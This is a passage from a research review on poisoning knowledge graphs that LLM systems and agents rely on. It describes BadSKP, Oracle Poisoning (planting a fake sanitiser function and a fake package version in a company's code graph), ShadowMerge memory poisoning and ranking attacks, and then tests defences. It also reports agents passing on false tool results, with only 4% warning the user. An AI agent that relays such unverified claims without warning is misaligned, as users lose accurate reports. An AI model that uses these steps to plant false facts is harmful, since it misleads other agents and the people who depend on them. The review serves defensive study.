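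BadSKP is a backdoor attack that affects any question about a chosen entity. Like ROAR, the attack on threat-intelligence and medical graphs, it first works out the desired vectors and then looks for data that would produce them. The attacker picks a target for the language model's internal state, such as its average state when it refuses to answer, and adjusts the vectors of the nodes around the chosen entity to move the model's state towards that target. The attacker then searches for fluent text that the system would encode as similar vectors, and adds it to the descriptions of the entity and of up to 15 new nodes linked to it.

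This attack requires far more knowledge of the system than Zhao and colleagues' attack does. The attacker has to know how the system retrieves facts and needs copies of the graph encoder and the language model, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a worst case. Knowledge of the graph's structure matters much less, since the new nodes all connect to one entity through a relation fixed in advance. The attacker also has to change the entity's description, which Zhao and colleagues don't allow.

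The table compares BadSKP with two attacks that try to influence the model only through text. It gives the range of success rates across four chosen entities, with 300 questions about each.

| System | Attacker's goal | Text-only attacks | BadSKP |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-retriever | refusal | 0–3% | 93–100% |
| G-retriever | irrelevant answer | 33–62% | 88–100% |
| GNP | refusal | 0–13% | 70–88% |
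| GNP | irrelevant answer | 67–88% | 80–91% |

Accuracy on other questions fell by at most five percentage points. An attacker who supplied the system's graph module as well as the false data succeeded against G-retriever 87% to 100% of the time, even after the system's owner retrained the module on clean data.

The text-only attacks clearly failed to cause refusals, but they often produced irrelevant answers, and on GNP they did so almost as often as BadSKP. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes. The clean systems got 27% to 45% of their other questions wrong, and the paper gives no error rate for the attacked questions without an attack. The paper also counts an attack as successful if the output contains a particular string, which works better for refusals than for irrelevant answers, since those have no fixed wording.

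The protection also depends on the graph encoder. With two of the four encoders that Lyu and colleagues tried in G-retriever, a simple handwritten instruction caused refusals in 62% and 44% of cases. The same instruction caused irrelevant answers in 74% and 81% of cases, while BadSKP did so in 70% with each encoder.

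## Agents that query a company's graph

The attacks on KG-RAG have to get a false fact past a retriever, but an agent that queries a graph as a database has no such filter. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, tested how agents respond to false query results. They call the attack Oracle Poisoning because the agent treats the graph as an oracle that it trusts without checking.

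### The system and its weak points

The target was a graph of a company's code, stored in the Neo4j database. The graph records which functions call each other, which packages a project depends on, and where software sends its monitoring data. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to tools and data.

All the agents' sessions shared one database login that didn't limit what each user could do, so anyone who could query the graph could also change it. An outsider could get the same access by tricking an employee into running a prepared query, or could tamper with the software that loads data into the graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five conditions that make a system vulnerable:

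- AI agents query a structured store of data.
- The attacker can write to the store, often because agents share a login.
- Nothing records where each entry came from.
- Agents treat query results as true.
- Nothing checks the entries against the original source, such as the code itself.

Four other code-analysis products appear, from public documentation, to meet these conditions fully or partly, but the team didn't attack them. The team also writes that MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has no category for poisoning the data that a running system looks up. The ATLAS entry *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* comes close, since it covers false information placed where an agent's tool will retrieve it.

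### An invented safety check

The main scenario concerns SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. A sanitising function prevents this by cleaning the input first. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added three functions to the company's graph, linked in this order: one that receives a user's request, a sanitising function called ValidateAndSanitizeInput that doesn't exist anywhere in the company's code, and one that runs the database query.

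Before the change, the agent replied that it couldn't confirm any sanitising step. Afterwards, it followed the chain of calls and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated. In a follow-up test, the agent also saw the company's work records, which didn't mention the sanitiser. It dismissed the omission, saying that such records don't cover every code change.

This was easier than hiding a real flaw. The team had also invented the function that receives the request, so the graph held nothing about it that could contradict the false chain. A real attacker would have to attach the sanitiser to an existing function, which already has its own links.

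In another scenario, the team added a false entry for version 99.0.1 of a package, and the agent reported it as the latest version and gave the attacker's download address. In another, they added a false monitoring account, and the agent reported that the company was collecting security events, although the account's address belonged to the attacker. The team deleted all their test nodes afterwards.

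### What 269 out of 269 measures

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured how often models accept such data, using a stand-in for the company's graph. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a graph-query tool that ignored the query and always returned the three false functions, and asked each model 30 times whether SQL injection was mitigated. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. A repeat with a real Neo4j test database gave consistent results, and all nine models also accepted the false package version in all 270 trials.

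The conditions made this outcome likely. The tool returned only a chain of calls with a sanitiser in the middle, and the model was told to answer yes or no and had no other source to consult. That evidence supported "yes". The trials therefore show that these models take a tool's output at face value, but they don't measure how often an agent with several sources would be wrong.

Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the prompt asked for an analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged instead of giving a verdict, so the lower rates don't show that they recognised the data as false.

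Claude Sonnet 4.6's result also depends on the scoring. Six of its 30 answers included caveats, and the raters initially classed them as mixed. If only clear acceptance counts, its rate is 80%, and the other eight models remain at 100%.

Models usually rejected visibly dangerous content. In one scenario, the graph presented insecure code as the company's established pattern, including code that skips security certificate checks. Three models each accepted this in zero to two of ten trials.

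How the data arrived seemed to determine whether GPT-5.1 accepted the false claim. It never did when the prompt contained the data as text, but always did when it obtained the data through the tool. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute the difference solely to delivery, although the prompts also differed in wording. A further experiment found the opposite effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted the claim every time when the data came in the user's message, but between 40% and 100% of the time, depending on the rest of the prompt, when a tool returned the data as plain text.

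### Names that look right

The next experiment varied how convincing the false entries were. OWASP, which appears in the table, is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The percentages are the share of trials in which the model accepted the false claim.

| Attacker's skill | False entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | suspicious name, such as hack_sanitize_v2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
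| Basic | reasonable name, but a flaw such as the wrong file extension | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Competent | correct naming conventions and a reference to OWASP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert | also cites a code review, a security audit and other checks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say they counted only clear acceptance here, which conflicts with the 80% they report elsewhere for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the competent level.

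The levels have the same pattern of links but different names and supporting details. An embedding model, which ignores names, would treat hack_sanitize_v2 and ValidateAndSanitizeInput alike. A language model gets most of its evidence from the name. Without names, the false result is only a chain in which e1 calls e2 and e2 calls e3, with nothing to connect it to SQL injection.

Names therefore matter far more here than in ROAR, where the attacker chooses facts for their effect on vectors. But the attacker doesn't need to know the names in advance, because the shared login allows reading as well as writing. The team began by querying the graph for its schema, naming conventions and valuable targets, and also worked out which queries agents were likely to send. An attacker who could write but not read, perhaps by tampering with the data before it is loaded, would have to guess the conventions.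 Small mistakes lowered acceptance from 100% to 32% or less.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a correct name from that of the reference to OWASP, because both change at the same level. Another comparison changed only the names. The team had put "SecurityTest_V2_" in front of the false names to make cleanup safer. When the prompt contained the data as text, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the claim in all 20 trials with this prefix and in none without it. The prefix increased acceptance here, although Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe it as a minor cue for scepticism. Perhaps it suggested that someone had tested the function's security.

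### Newer models and other tools

Newer models have replaced the nine in these tests. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested some later ones in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, although not with knowledge graphs. In one experiment, they replaced the correct answer in web search results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, 14 models repeated the wrong answer 68% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which answered a smaller set of questions, did so about half the time. These four still gave the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

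Those agents could search again, and the questions were about public facts that their models might have learned in training. An agent that queries a graph of a company's private code has less to check the answer against, so it may be easier to mislead.

The plausibility of the false answer mattered in these tests too. When it belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the 14 models repeated it only 13% of the time.

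Models can repeat a false result even when their reasoning mentions a conflict. In tests with a tool that runs code, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the cases where they gave the false result. Across the search and code tests, only 4% of the answers that repeated false data warned the user.

It is unclear whether stronger models are more cautious. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally repeated fewer false results, though not with every tool. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that in agents that consult a graph neural network, stronger language models adopted the network's output more completely.

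### Tests of the defences

The simplest defence is to give agents read-only access, so that nobody can change the graph through an agent's connection. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend this as the main barrier but didn't test it experimentally. Neo4j's own MCP server has a read-only mode that hides the tools for writing, but it is off by default. Read-only access wouldn't stop an attacker who tampers with the software that loads the graph.

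The table shows the defences the team tested, each with up to three models. "Accepted" means the model treated the false data as true, and "withdrew" means it took back its first answer.

| Defence | Trials per model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second tool that searches the source code | 8–10 | accepted in 0–25%, down from 100% |
| An earlier snapshot of the graph, for new nodes | not given | flagged the new node as suspicious |
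| An earlier snapshot of the graph, for changed properties | 29–30 | accepted in 97–100% |
| Warnings in the system prompt | not given | no measurable effect |
| A second prompt that raises general doubts | 30 | withdrew in 73–100%, for both false and genuine data |
| A second prompt that names the false function | 30 | withdrew in 97–100% |

The second tool was the most promising of these. It reported that the sanitiser didn't appear in the source code, and the agents usually pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. To get round this, an attacker would also have to plant a false source file, which would normally have to pass a code review.

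The second source has to be one where a missing entry is evidence that the thing doesn't exist or didn't happen. A function missing from the code doesn't exist, but a repair missing from the work records may still have happened, which may be why the agent explained away the missing work records but not the missing code. The test used few trials, and its "not found" was unambiguous, so results could be worse with less conclusive evidence.

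Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, found a similar pattern in agents that use published write-ups to look for security flaws. In one task, the agent rejected a false write-up because the program's code contradicted it. In another, the agent adopted a false claim about an outside component, and the task's files contained no evidence about it. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted, but both models adopted others.

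An earlier snapshot of the graph reveals a recently added node. The snapshot didn't help when the attacker changed an existing function's properties to record that the security team had reviewed it. A genuine repair could produce the same two snapshots, so the models couldn't distinguish the attack from a repair using them alone.

The prompt warnings told models to verify tool responses independently, but in the main tests the models had only the poisoned tool and could not do so. Yang and colleagues had slightly more success with agents that could make further calls. Asking six models to check conflicting results lowered the share of false results they repeated from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also found only modest gains from sceptical prompts. In its tests, agents given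 persistent false feedback could do worse than agents given none.

The second prompt came after the model had answered. Its general form asked whether any of the data could be unreliable. Each model withdrew its answer exactly as often for genuine data as for false data, so this form was useless for telling them apart.

Asking whether an attacker could have inserted the sanitiser seems to work much better. But Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues don't report how often the same question makes a model treat a genuine function as suspect, and the rate could be high given the false alarms from the general version. A defender who knows which function to ask about has also found the main clue already.

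### Planting a false memory

An attacker doesn't need write access if the agent itself writes to the graph. Some agents extract facts from their conversations and store them as a graph, which several users may share. In *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has an ordinary account and sends the agent one message meant to mislead another user later. The attacker can't see the graph, but chooses a target question in advance and works out the correct answer from public information.

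For the attack to work, the software must extract the false relation from the message, merge it into the graph beside the right entity, and retrieve it when the other user asks the question. In one example, the question is whether nitric oxide is crucial to certain effects of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, and the correct answer is yes. If the attacker just states that the answer is no, the software may extract nothing, attach the claim to another entity, or rank it too low to retrieve. ShadowMerge instead aims to attach a "not crucial" relation to nitric oxide, where the software stores it next to the true relation without resolving the conflict.

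To choose the entity, the attacker builds a surrogate graph from public questions and multiplies three estimates: how reliably software extracts the entity, how unambiguous its name is, and what share of likely questions would reach it. Suppose the target question is whether Al Pacino stars in *Heat*. With made-up estimates, Pacino might score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49. *Heat* might reach more questions but score only 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.22 because its name is also an ordinary word, so the attacker would attach the false relation to Pacino.

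Next, the attacker chooses a relation type that they expect the software to treat as equivalent to the true one, and a false value that fits it. To do this, the attacker uses an embedding model with the same distance as in TransE. Finally, a language model writes many versions of the message. The attacker keeps one that sounds natural and that public search software matches with the target question but not with unrelated ones.

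Luo and colleagues tested ShadowMerge on an agent that used GPT-5.5 and Mem0, a program that gives agents a memory. They asked 565 target questions in three areas and compared ShadowMerge with a plain false statement, with MINJA (an earlier attack on text memories), and with GragPoison, which they adapted to use up to four ordinary messages. The table shows the success rates.

| Attack | Medical questions | Shopping | Office and household tools | Average |
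|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 29.3% |
| GragPoison | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

Accuracy on unrelated questions was 97.3% after the attack, compared with 98.4% without it.

ShadowMerge and GragPoison differed most at retrieval. The software extracted ShadowMerge's false relation and merged it beside the right entity in 96% of cases, and retrieved it in 95%. GragPoison's retrieval rate was 58%. Once the agent had ShadowMerge's false relation, it almost always gave the attacker's answer, even though the memory also contained a genuine interaction about the same entity. However, the agent had been instructed to use relevant evidence from memory.

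These memories were very small, which probably helped the attacker. Each contained 20 background interactions, one genuine interaction about the target entity and the attacker's message. The software retrieved the top ten results. With 40 background interactions, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on a subset of the questions. A company's shared memory could contain thousands of interactions, so the attacker's message would face much more competition for those ten places.

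On the same subset, replacing any one of the three steps with a simpler version lowered the success rate from 91% to between 54% and 57%. The attack also succeeded on 80% of the tool questions with Graphiti, another memory program, compared with 92% with Mem0. Mem0 has removed graph memory from its open-source software and now offers it only on its hosted platform, so the main results may not apply to the current product.

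Luo and colleagues tested one defence, rewording a message before the agent stores it, and applied it only to the attacker's message. The attack's average success rate stayed at 91.3%, falling from 90% to 80% for shopping but rising slightly in the other two areas. Rewording changes a message's style but keeps the entity, relation and value that the software extracts. Luo and colleagues suggest that software should instead look for conflicting relations, check whether a user has the authority to change a fact, and limit which users see unresolved conflicts, but they didn't test these ideas.

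### Changing an answer with true facts

Checking who wrote each fact may not be enough, because an attacker can also change which genuine facts the agent sees. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in memories with several users. The victim's agent receives only facts from the victim or people the victim trusts, but the attacker's links affect which of these facts it receives.

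HippoRAG 2, for example, ranks stored passages with a version of PageRank, in which score flows along links from the entities in the question. If the attacker adds a link from one of those entities to a passage, the passage gains approximately

(1 − α) × π × w / (w + s)

Here π is the entity's score, w is the weight of the new link and s is the total weight of the entity's existing links. The constant α, which is 0.5 in HippoRAG 2, is the share of the score that returns to the question's entities at each step. If π is 0.4, w is 1 and s is 4, the gain is 0.04. A passage with a score of 0.03 would rise to 0.07 and displace the last selected passage if that passage had a score of 0.06.

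This calculation uses only structural information, so an attacker could do it on a graph of bare identifiers after finding out which identifiers the question concerns. Fei and colleagues used such calculations on a new graph to predict which selections an attacker could change, and the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly.

Adding six links to the graph changed what HippoRAG 2 selected for up to half of the questions it answered through its graph. Researchers inserted the links directly to measure this effect, although HippoRAG 2 accepts only text. Graphiti is simpler to attack because it can rank facts by how often users mention them. When an attacker resubmitted a few of the victim's own facts, 70% of the agent's 66 correct answers became wrong.

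In one test, a filter that discarded selected passages near the attacker's links kept the correct passage for only 17% of attacked questions, compared with 50% without a defence, because the attacker's links led to the victim's own passages. Fei and colleagues instead propose ignoring a user's links when ranking results for someone else, unless the links touch a record that the same user wrote. With this rule, Graphiti's agent kept all but one of its 66 correct answers.

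## Defences and how well they work

Read-only access stops an agent's users from changing a company's graph, but an open graph such as Wikidata depends on edits from strangers. Its editors therefore restrict who can change some entities and review what people add to the rest.

### Checking edits to an open graph

The simplest control is semi-protection, which prevents anonymous users and new accounts from editing an entity. Wikidata's editors agreed to semi-protect every entity used on at least 500 pages across Wikipedia and other Wikimedia projects, according to Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker.

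According to another task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the policy dates to 2019, and administrators had been reluctant to protect entities for long periods because this would stop the many Wikipedia writers without an established Wikidata account from linking new articles to Wikidata. A Phabricator user adds that protection can also keep Wikidata from registering that a Wikipedia page has moved, which breaks the links between language versions.

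Semi-protection covers the entities whose errors would appear on the most pages. Attacks on embedding models work best on entities with few facts, which are probably less prominent and so less likely to be protected. Semi-protection also doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to open an account and wait.

For everything else, volunteers review edits, using software to decide which to check first. Trokhymovych and colleagues built Graph2Text, which estimates how likely other editors are to revert an edit. It turns the edit into text by replacing each identifier with its English name, so the false fact about *Heat* would become something like "insert: Heat, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola". A language model trained on past edits scores this text. A second model combines the score with information about the user, such as the account's age.

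With Graph2Text, volunteers would have to review 29% of all edits to find 99% of those that others later reverted, compared with 55% under the older system, ORES. To find 90%, they would have to review 9%. When the test relied on an experienced editor's judgements of 755 edits instead of on reverts, the figures for Graph2Text were 30% and 15%.

Graph2Text flags edits by anonymous users 4.4 times as often as those by registered users. Anonymous users do vandalise more, but a version that ignored who made the edit reduced the ratio to 2.1, although it was less accurate. Graph2Text is therefore somewhat less likely to flag the same malicious edit if the attacker has an established account.

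In July 2026, Wikimedia began using the model to publish a risk score for each Wikidata edit in a public stream, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. In a five-minute sample, Wikidata received about five edits per second, with a peak of about twelve. The extra load slowed the scoring service, and engineers increased its graphics processors from two to three.

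Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies data to other organisations, requested the model. It also attaches the scores to the Wikidata entries it delivers, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata* describes. If the scoring fails, Enterprise delivers the entry without a score. An organisation that uses the data could hold back risky edits until someone has checked them, but Wikidata will already have published them.

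The scores depend on entity names. About 9% of the identifiers in the research data had no English name, so the model received the word "unknown" instead. When engineers replaced a stored list of names with current ones from Wikidata, the scores of three of six test edits changed, as shown in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*. One rose from 0.05 to 0.44.

Graph2Text would probably miss a careful attack. Its training data counted edits as bad if other editors had reverted them, so a false fact that nobody noticed counted as good. "Despacito" is obviously wrong as a national anthem, but the claim that Coppola directed *Heat* is plausible because he is a director and it is a film. The language model might detect a false director for a famous film, but not for an obscure one. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested the system on ordinary edits, not on facts chosen to mislead software. They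 published the code and data so that the community could inspect the system, but acknowledge that this could help someone design edits that get past it.

### Looking for facts that don't fit

Programs that build knowledge graphs automatically make many mistakes. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the facts in NELL, one such graph, are wrong, or roughly 600,000 triples. Owners could also use the error detectors developed for these graphs to look for facts an attacker has added.

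Some detectors learn common patterns in the graph and flag triples that break them. The detector HEAR checks whether the other paths between two entities support the link between them. CAGED treats each triple as a node in a new graph and estimates its credibility. It also has a gate that limits the influence of doubtful triples on the rest (*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*, 2025). The method in *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) looks for a small set of triples from which it can reconstruct the graph, then flags any triple that the reconstruction leaves out.

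All of these methods assume that an error disagrees with the facts around it. In the eight-fact film graph, Coppola directed both films that have a known director, and *Heat* shares an actor with one of them. A detector would therefore be unlikely to reject the false claim that Coppola directed *Heat*. The true director, Michael Mann, might look more suspicious if added, because he would have no other links.

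A detector that reads names could do better. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025) uses several agents to judge each triple together with the links around its two entities. One of its example errors, (Harvard University, is located in, New York), fits the schema. To catch it, the agents need either a conflicting fact in the graph or some knowledge of Harvard.

### False facts that protect a graph

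Detectors have also been tested on false facts that were designed to be hard to find, but were meant to protect the graph. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a method for companies that fear someone will steal their graph and use it privately. The owner plants false facts throughout the graph. A thief can't tell them apart from the true ones, but authorised users have a key that filters them out.

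AURA first looks for the smallest set of entities that includes at least one end of every link. In the film graph, this set is Coppola, Pacino and Brando. Choosing the three entities with the most links (*The Godfather*, Coppola and Pacino) would miss the link between Brando and *Apocalypse Now*.

Finding the exact answer took almost an hour for a graph of 150,000 entities, and the program couldn't solve one with 180,000 in a reasonable time. For larger graphs, AURA uses an approximation. It scores each entity u by comparing its degree with the degrees of its neighbours v:

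M(u) = Σ degree(u) / degree(v)

Pacino scores 3/3 + 3/1 + 3/1 = 7. *The Godfather* has the same number of links but scores only 3.5, because its neighbours are better connected. AURA picks the entity with the highest score, removes it and its links, recalculates the scores and repeats until no links remain. Here it picks Pacino, Coppola and then Brando, which happens to be the best possible set. On a graph with 1.76 million entities, AURA found a set of 19,924 that touches all 5.8 million facts.

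AURA then creates two kinds of false information about each chosen entity:

- For false links, a link prediction model completes a fact about the entity, and AURA takes the most plausible answers other than the original one. An example is (Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese).
- For false entities, a language model names something of the same kind, and AURA gives it a copy of all the original's links. One example is a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania*, directed by James Cameron.

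The first method can produce true facts by accident because it rules out only the answer it started from. If a film has two genres, the supposedly false genre could be the film's other genre.

AURA chooses between these candidates by adding each to the graph in turn and having a question-answering system answer a set of questions. It turns the answers with and without the candidate into vectors, and keeps the candidate that changes the answer vectors most on average.

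Finally, AURA tags every entity and link as genuine or false and encrypts the tags. The encryption must include randomness, because otherwise all the genuine facts would have the same encrypted tag. An authorised system decrypts the tags after retrieval and discards the false facts. In the tests, its answers always matched those from the original graph, and queries took 1% to 14% longer. The answers match because the system retrieves everything relevant to a question. If it retrieved only the top ten facts, false facts could displace true ones before being discarded.

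Systems that used the stolen graph failed on about 95% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. On the film questions in MetaQA, 57% of these failures mixed true and false information. For example, a system that had called a film a drama and thriller now called it a thriller, drama and comedy.

### What the detectors missed

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of cleaning the MetaQA graph after planting 252,145 false facts in it.

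| Method | What it uses | False facts found |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | unusual statistics, such as the number of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec | how well a fact fits its surroundings | 3.3% |
| Either of these two | both | 5.5% |
| SEKA | a combination of structure and meaning | 5.5% |
| TransE | plausibility scores from a model trained on the clean graph | 19.8% |

The last test gave the thief an unrealistic advantage, but 80.2% of the false facts remained, and the system's failure rate on previously correct questions fell only from 94.7% to 82.3%.

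These results suggest that a defender can't rely on such detectors to find false facts that respect the schema and the local structure. But the tests differ from an attack in several ways, including the share of facts that are false. The clean MetaQA graph has only 134,741 facts, so almost two-thirds of the altered graph was false. A detector that learns what is normal from such a graph learns mostly from false facts. An attacker's few false facts would be among mostly true ones, which might make them easier to notice.

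Wang and colleagues call the Node2Vec test semantic, but Node2Vec calculates its vectors from paths through the graph and, like TransE, doesn't read names. The experiment doesn't include a detector based on a language model. Such a detector might well flag the false claim that Martin Scorsese directed *Titanic*, but it would have much less information for checking a company's private facts.

ODDBALL found only 4.1% of the false facts when AURA planted a mixture of false links and false entities, which is also surprisingly low given the other figures. AURA adds one false link or one false entity for each entity it chooses, and MetaQA has only 43,234 entities, so at least 83% of the false facts must be links copied to false entities. When Wang and colleagues planted only false entities, ODDBALL found about 21% of the false facts.

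Copying an entity's links also leaves a trace, because the copy and the original have nearly the same neighbours. Searching for such pairs would probably expose many of the false entities, but without names it would be hard to tell which entity in each pair was the copy.

The paper doesn't report how many genuine facts the detectors flagged, which matters even more to a defender than to a thief. Suppose an attacker has added 20 false facts to a graph of 310,000. A detector that finds 19.8% of them and flags only 1% of the genuine facts would flag about four false facts and 3,100 genuine ones, and someone would have to check them all.

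### Recording where facts came from

AURA's tags resemble a record of each fact's origin. An owner could use similar tags against poisoning, by tagging every fact that arrives through an approved route and ignoring any fact without a valid tag. This would stop an attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key needed to create valid tags.

AURA's tag contains only an encrypted yes or no, so an attacker could copy the tag of a genuine fact onto a false one. Preventing this would require a tag that depends on the fact itself, such as a digital signature covering the whole triple.

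A false claim could still carry a valid tag, for example if a security company's software extracts it from a planted threat report and submits it by the approved route. Once someone discovers that the report is false, the owner could use the record to find and remove everything that came from it. To reject the claim in advance, the owner would need to know which sources to doubt, as with the trust labels tested against GragPoison.

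### Training embedding models to tolerate errors

Another approach trains the model to tolerate errors that remain in the graph. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, add random noise to entity vectors during training. The model learns scores whose slope at the shifted position points back towards the original position. This should reduce the damage from small shifts.

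They tested this on FB15k-237 by adding noise to the entity vectors. The table shows the results for one model, TuckER. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly, and reliably enough under noise to guarantee with 99.9% confidence that a small enough shift in the vectors can't change the answer.

| Training | MRR with less noise | MRR with more noise | Certified accuracy |
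|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.255 | 0.141 | 25.3% |
| With denoising | 0.294 | 0.286 | 25.3% |

Denoising doubled the MRR under heavier noise, but it didn't increase the share of questions with a guarantee. The average size of the guaranteed shift rose by only about 1%. Without noise, the method improved performance by about 0.4%, so its main drawback is the additional training.

The experiment is weak evidence about poisoning, because Song and colleagues added random noise to the vectors without changing any facts. A false fact acts earlier, as in the TransE example, where the false director moved *Heat* to the wrong place during training. Denoising would only make the model less sensitive to small shifts around that place. An attacker also chooses the direction of the shift, whereas random noise is equally likely to push a vector in any direction.

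Combining several models may be more useful. Sharma and colleagues report that an ensemble performed significantly better than individual embedding models on graphs with noisy triples. An ensemble may also help against deliberate attacks. ROAR's added facts lost much of their effect when the attacker prepared them with the wrong type of model, so a false fact might affect one member more than the others. But this is an inference, and an attacker who knew the members could prepare the attack against all of them. Running several models also multiplies the computation needed for training.

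Filtering and adversarial training, the two defences tested against ROAR, had a measurable cost in accuracy and did little against added facts.

### Training a language model on corrupted graphs

In *DMI-RAG*, a 2026 poster, Fei, Fei and colleagues train the language model that reads the retrieved facts. They consider an attacker who can add links, delete links, or change their relation type. In the film graph, the attacker could add a false director for *Heat*, delete Coppola's birthplace, or change "starring" to "directed by" in a fact about Pacino.

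The training has two parts. The first is meant to help with facts whose meaning is wrong. The language model sees pairs of answers to the same question, one based on a clean graph and one on a corrupted graph, and learns to prefer the answer based on the clean graph. The second part deals with missing or misplaced links. It trains the system to represent the retrieved part of the graph with vectors that are similar for a clean graph and a harmless variation of it, but different for a corrupted version.

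The defence uses three models. One produces harmless variations, for instance by dropping a few links, another produces plausible-looking corruptions, and the third answers questions. As the third model improves, the second has to produce more convincing corruptions, and the cycle repeats three or four times.

Fei and colleagues tested DMI-RAG with a Qwen model, corrupting up to 30% of the links in a graph drawn from Wikidata. They divided the changes equally among additions, deletions and altered relations. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA. ATM, the strongest alternative, also trains the model on adversarial examples but treats the retrieved facts as ordinary text.

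| | Ordinary fine-tuning | ATM | DMI-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 38.2 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| 30% of links corrupted | 19.5 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| Relative loss | 49.0% | 29.9% | 13.9% |

On the corrupted graph, DMI-RAG's accuracy was 20.3 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. About eight of those points reflect better general performance, since it had a similar lead on the clean graph. With 10% of the links corrupted, DMI-RAG lost 4.2% of its accuracy, while ATM lost 12.3%. DMI-RAG also beat competing methods by more than eight points on two other sets of multi-step questions.

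Accuracy fell by 8.3 points without the repeated cycle of harder corruptions, by 4.0 points without training on the pairs of answers, and by 2.2 points without training on the vectors.

Each round of training takes about 13 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, so three or four rounds require roughly 620 to 830 processor-hours. Answering a question takes 38% longer, which the poster describes as negligible.

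Corrupting 30% of a graph's links at random is a different test from a targeted attack, because most random changes would lie far from the path to any given answer. The attack on KG-RAG by Zhao and colleagues needed only 20 triples per question because it placed them where the system would search. The poster gives no results against this or any other published attack.

The poster describes three attackers who know how the defence works. The first targets the training on answers, the second keeps its changes small, and the third tries to defeat both parts of the training at once. Fei and colleagues conclude that all three fail. They argue that the first and third fail because a change that gets past one part of the defence becomes detectable by the other, and that a fixed component of the system absorbs the second attacker's small changes. They report a 100% detection rate against the first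 attacker, but give no accuracy figures for any of the three. The poster also doesn't explain what counts as detection in a system whose output is an answer. The results against ordinary corruption are therefore much better supported than the claim that the defence withstands attackers who adapt to it.

A model trained this way probably would not catch a false fact that completes a plausible path. If the retrieved facts include both Coppola and Mann as directors of *Heat*, the model may have learned to weigh them against related facts or its stored information about films. If the graph lists Coppola as the only director, nothing in its structure is missing or out of place, so the model could reject the answer only if it already had a better one stored.

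A system could also look for false facts when a question arrives, by splitting the question into steps and checking each one. For a question about the birthplace of the director of *Heat*, the first step is to find the director. Checking this step could help, since a false director is easier to spot than a false birthplace several links away. But if the check relies on the poisoned graph, the false fact can pass. An independent source would be better, like the source code that exposed the invented function in the tests with agents.

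### Hiding names or links

Owners might also try to withhold the information attackers need. Hiding entity names would make it harder to choose a target or write a false entry that would convince an agent, but it would do little against an attacker who chooses facts for their effect on an embedding model's vectors.

Hiding the names would also weaken several defences. Graph2Text would receive "unknown" in place of each name, and a volunteer who saw that e2's director was now e6 couldn't judge whether this was true. A language model could no longer detect contradictions between the graph and its own knowledge. An owner could hide the names only from outsiders and show them to reviewers and the software that checks new facts, but this isn't possible on a graph that anyone can edit.

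Wikidata hides one small piece of structural information, its list of heavily used entities that still lack protection. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the list is sensitive, so the bot that applies the protection can read it but the public can't. This also prevents ordinary editors from using the list to see where protection is missing.

AURA hides structure by surrounding the true links with false ones. This could hinder an attacker who steals a graph to prepare an attack on the original. In the ROAR experiments, half of a graph's facts were often enough to build a surrogate, but those facts were all true. A surrogate with two false facts for every true one would probably be much less useful, although nobody has tested this. The attacker would still learn the schema from the false links, because AURA makes them fit it.

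The protection makes the graph much larger, with MetaQA growing to almost three times its original size. The owner must also keep the key secret and make sure that every authorised system applies the filter, since any system that doesn't will give its users false answers.

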